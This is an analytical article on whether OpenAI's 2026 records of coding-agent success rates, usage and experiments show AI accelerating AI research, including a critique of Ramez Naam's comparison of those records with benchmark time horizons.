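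Missing outcomes also make the success rate uncertain. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 remain unclear, the reported success rate among tasks with known outcomes is 50 percent, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. An apparent success can also later prove to be wrong. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

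OpenAI could remove most of the selection effect by giving each new model the same sample of tasks from March. It would still have to keep the solutions out of the models' training data.

### More agents and more experiments

The volume of automated work grew even faster than the success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. By October the figure was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI, which points out that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results.

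An observer can easily find acceleration in figures such as the cost of this use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The September values below follow from the growth rates EconoTimes reports.

| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | About $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | About $11,200 | $23,000 |

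Median use grew about 2.5-fold and then 1.6-fold, so its growth slowed on a logarithmic scale. Use at the 90th percentile grew 1.6-fold and then twofold, so its growth sped up. Neither series measures research progress, and both rise if researchers switch to a more expensive model.

OpenAI's experiments are similarly hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, a month when researchers could do less with the company's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks from 20 July, and it placed new restrictions on Astra on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of what was freed went to other models. The company's total computing power had also grown, so the record wasn't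 due to agents alone.

A survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and computing power, losing 40 percent of the staff would slow research to 76 percent of its former speed (0.6^0.55), and losing 30 percent of the computing power would slow it to 85 percent (0.7^0.45). If these were the most respondents would give up, agents made research 1.17 to 1.32 times as fast. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have been comparing frontier agents with older ones rather than with no agents, which would make the full effect larger.

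In interviews, researchers complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop", which may be one reason the numbers are modest. They credited people with the sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

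### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had already doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself. On 21 November, three days after OpenAI's second report, he argued that OpenAI's records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He combined the records with figures Google had published for its Gemini 4 Argon model and worked out the length of the longest tasks that agents could complete with 80 percent success.

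In one comparison, Naam converts the leading ECI score on 1 September into a METR-style time horizon of 26.7 hours. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so OpenAI's estimate must be about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

| Benchmark or forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon inferred from the same model's ECI | 33 | 41 |
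| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon inferred from the leading ECI | 133 | 177 |

Agents complete 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours, but Naam's figure is only twelve minutes because it requires a higher success rate. As a rough check, suppose the tasks in OpenAI's two groups last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range. METR's curve then gives a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October and an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. The 80 percent horizon is close to Naam's figure, although calculating it means extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

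The two companies' records also partly support each other. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scores the same as GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of benchmarks, and Naam derives similar horizons for the two companies. Both sets of records could still share biases.

The comparison with AI 2027 combines two gaps. In that scenario, which the leaders of the AI Futures Project produced in 2025, AI systems can soon do tasks on their own that would take people years. On Naam's figures for OpenAI, the scenario is 3.4 times above what the model's benchmark scores imply (111/33), and the scores are 33 times above the work records. Only the first gap is a missed forecast of benchmark progress, and it was visible early. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that GPT-5 had an 80 percent time horizon of 25 minutes in the year that one of the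 scenario's curves was due to reach four hours.

Progress can also be slower than the fastest forecast but faster than most others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), whose extrapolation from ECI scores is among those Naam criticises, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly so.

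### Which objections survive

Naam's article addresses three objections, the first of which is to the use of the ECI. This objection greatly weakens the largest ratios. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon for 50 percent success, and 80 percent horizons have typically been about a fifth as long. That suggests an 80 percent horizon of a little over five hours, far below the 26.7 hours that Naam uses for September. Dividing five and a half hours by 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 27 instead of 133.

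A large gap remains, however. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a 33-fold gap is about 25 points. The conversion would have to be off by as much as the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to eliminate the gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This possibility doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare a company's benchmark results with that same company's work, but it does limit how far Naam can generalise. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. That is a good reason for Anthropic to publish more, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's agents are more reliable.

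The strongest objection to Naam's claim of slow growth is that some tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a problem whose cause is in a system the agent can't reach. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80 percent of them. Nobody has published the true share, but recalculating OpenAI's figures for different shares shows how much it matters.

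| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 to 133 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 1.0 to 3.0 hours | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

If none of the tasks were impossible, the 80 percent horizon barely grew in seven months, much as Naam found for June to October. If 20 percent were impossible, it more than doubled. The October horizon is still only 44 minutes, so impossible tasks can't explain most of the gap with benchmarks. But they could easily make steady growth look like stagnation, because agents approach a maximum success rate that doesn't depend on their ability.

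A fourth difference may explain more of the gap than any of these three. METR's task lengths are based mostly on the times of contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as engineers who already knew the code. OpenAI doesn't say whose working speed its time estimates assume. If they assume the speed of its own researchers, a 12-minute task could take a METR contractor 1 to 3.5 hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold.

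Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an employer can give an agent several hours of research and expect a reliable result. The size of the ratios is much less certain, and the ratios don't show how inaccurately the benchmarks measure progress.

An 80 percent success rate is also a demanding standard for work that people can check quickly. Suppose a researcher needs 15 minutes to explain a three-hour task and check the result. At March's 23 percent success rate, delegating the task saves 26 minutes on average, and at October's 46 percent, it saves 68. If explaining and checking take an hour, delegating the task loses 19 minutes on average at March's rate and saves 23 at October's. Agents can begin to speed up research long before they become reliable, especially when many of them can work at once.

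### Two dates cannot show acceleration

At 50 percent success, the rough calculation that excludes impossible tasks gives a doubling time of five months, compared with Kinniment and colleagues' benchmark figure of 3.6 months. The calculation is too rough to establish a clear difference between the two, so OpenAI's records support Naam's claim about slower growth mainly at the 80 percent level.

The March and October figures give only an average rate, so showing whether that growth is speeding up requires at least one more date. If the odds of success on tasks of two to four hours rose by a constant factor each month, the success rate was about 34 percent at the start of July. A rate of 28 percent then would have meant that growth sped up afterwards, and 40 percent would have meant that it slowed. OpenAI's September report charts the months from January to July, when success generally rose,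 but the November report changed the method, so an observer can't simply join the two series.

The starting month is also a problem. OpenAI has released data on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and METR's analysis of those data shows a sudden improvement at about March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. If it is right, much of the improvement since March is a one-time catch-up. That catch-up would also make agents built on the new models succeed more often, even if AI had not sped up the research that produced those models.

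In its September report, OpenAI considers its figures consistent with a widespread impression among staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the figures for code and experiments, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although AI is automating some parts of that work.

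OpenAI's records are good evidence that its agents do far more research work than they did at the start of 2026, and fairly good evidence that they do it better. But the records fit steady improvement as well as they fit acceleration. In November OpenAI again proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of how much AI speeds up AI development, but it gave no date for its own next figures.
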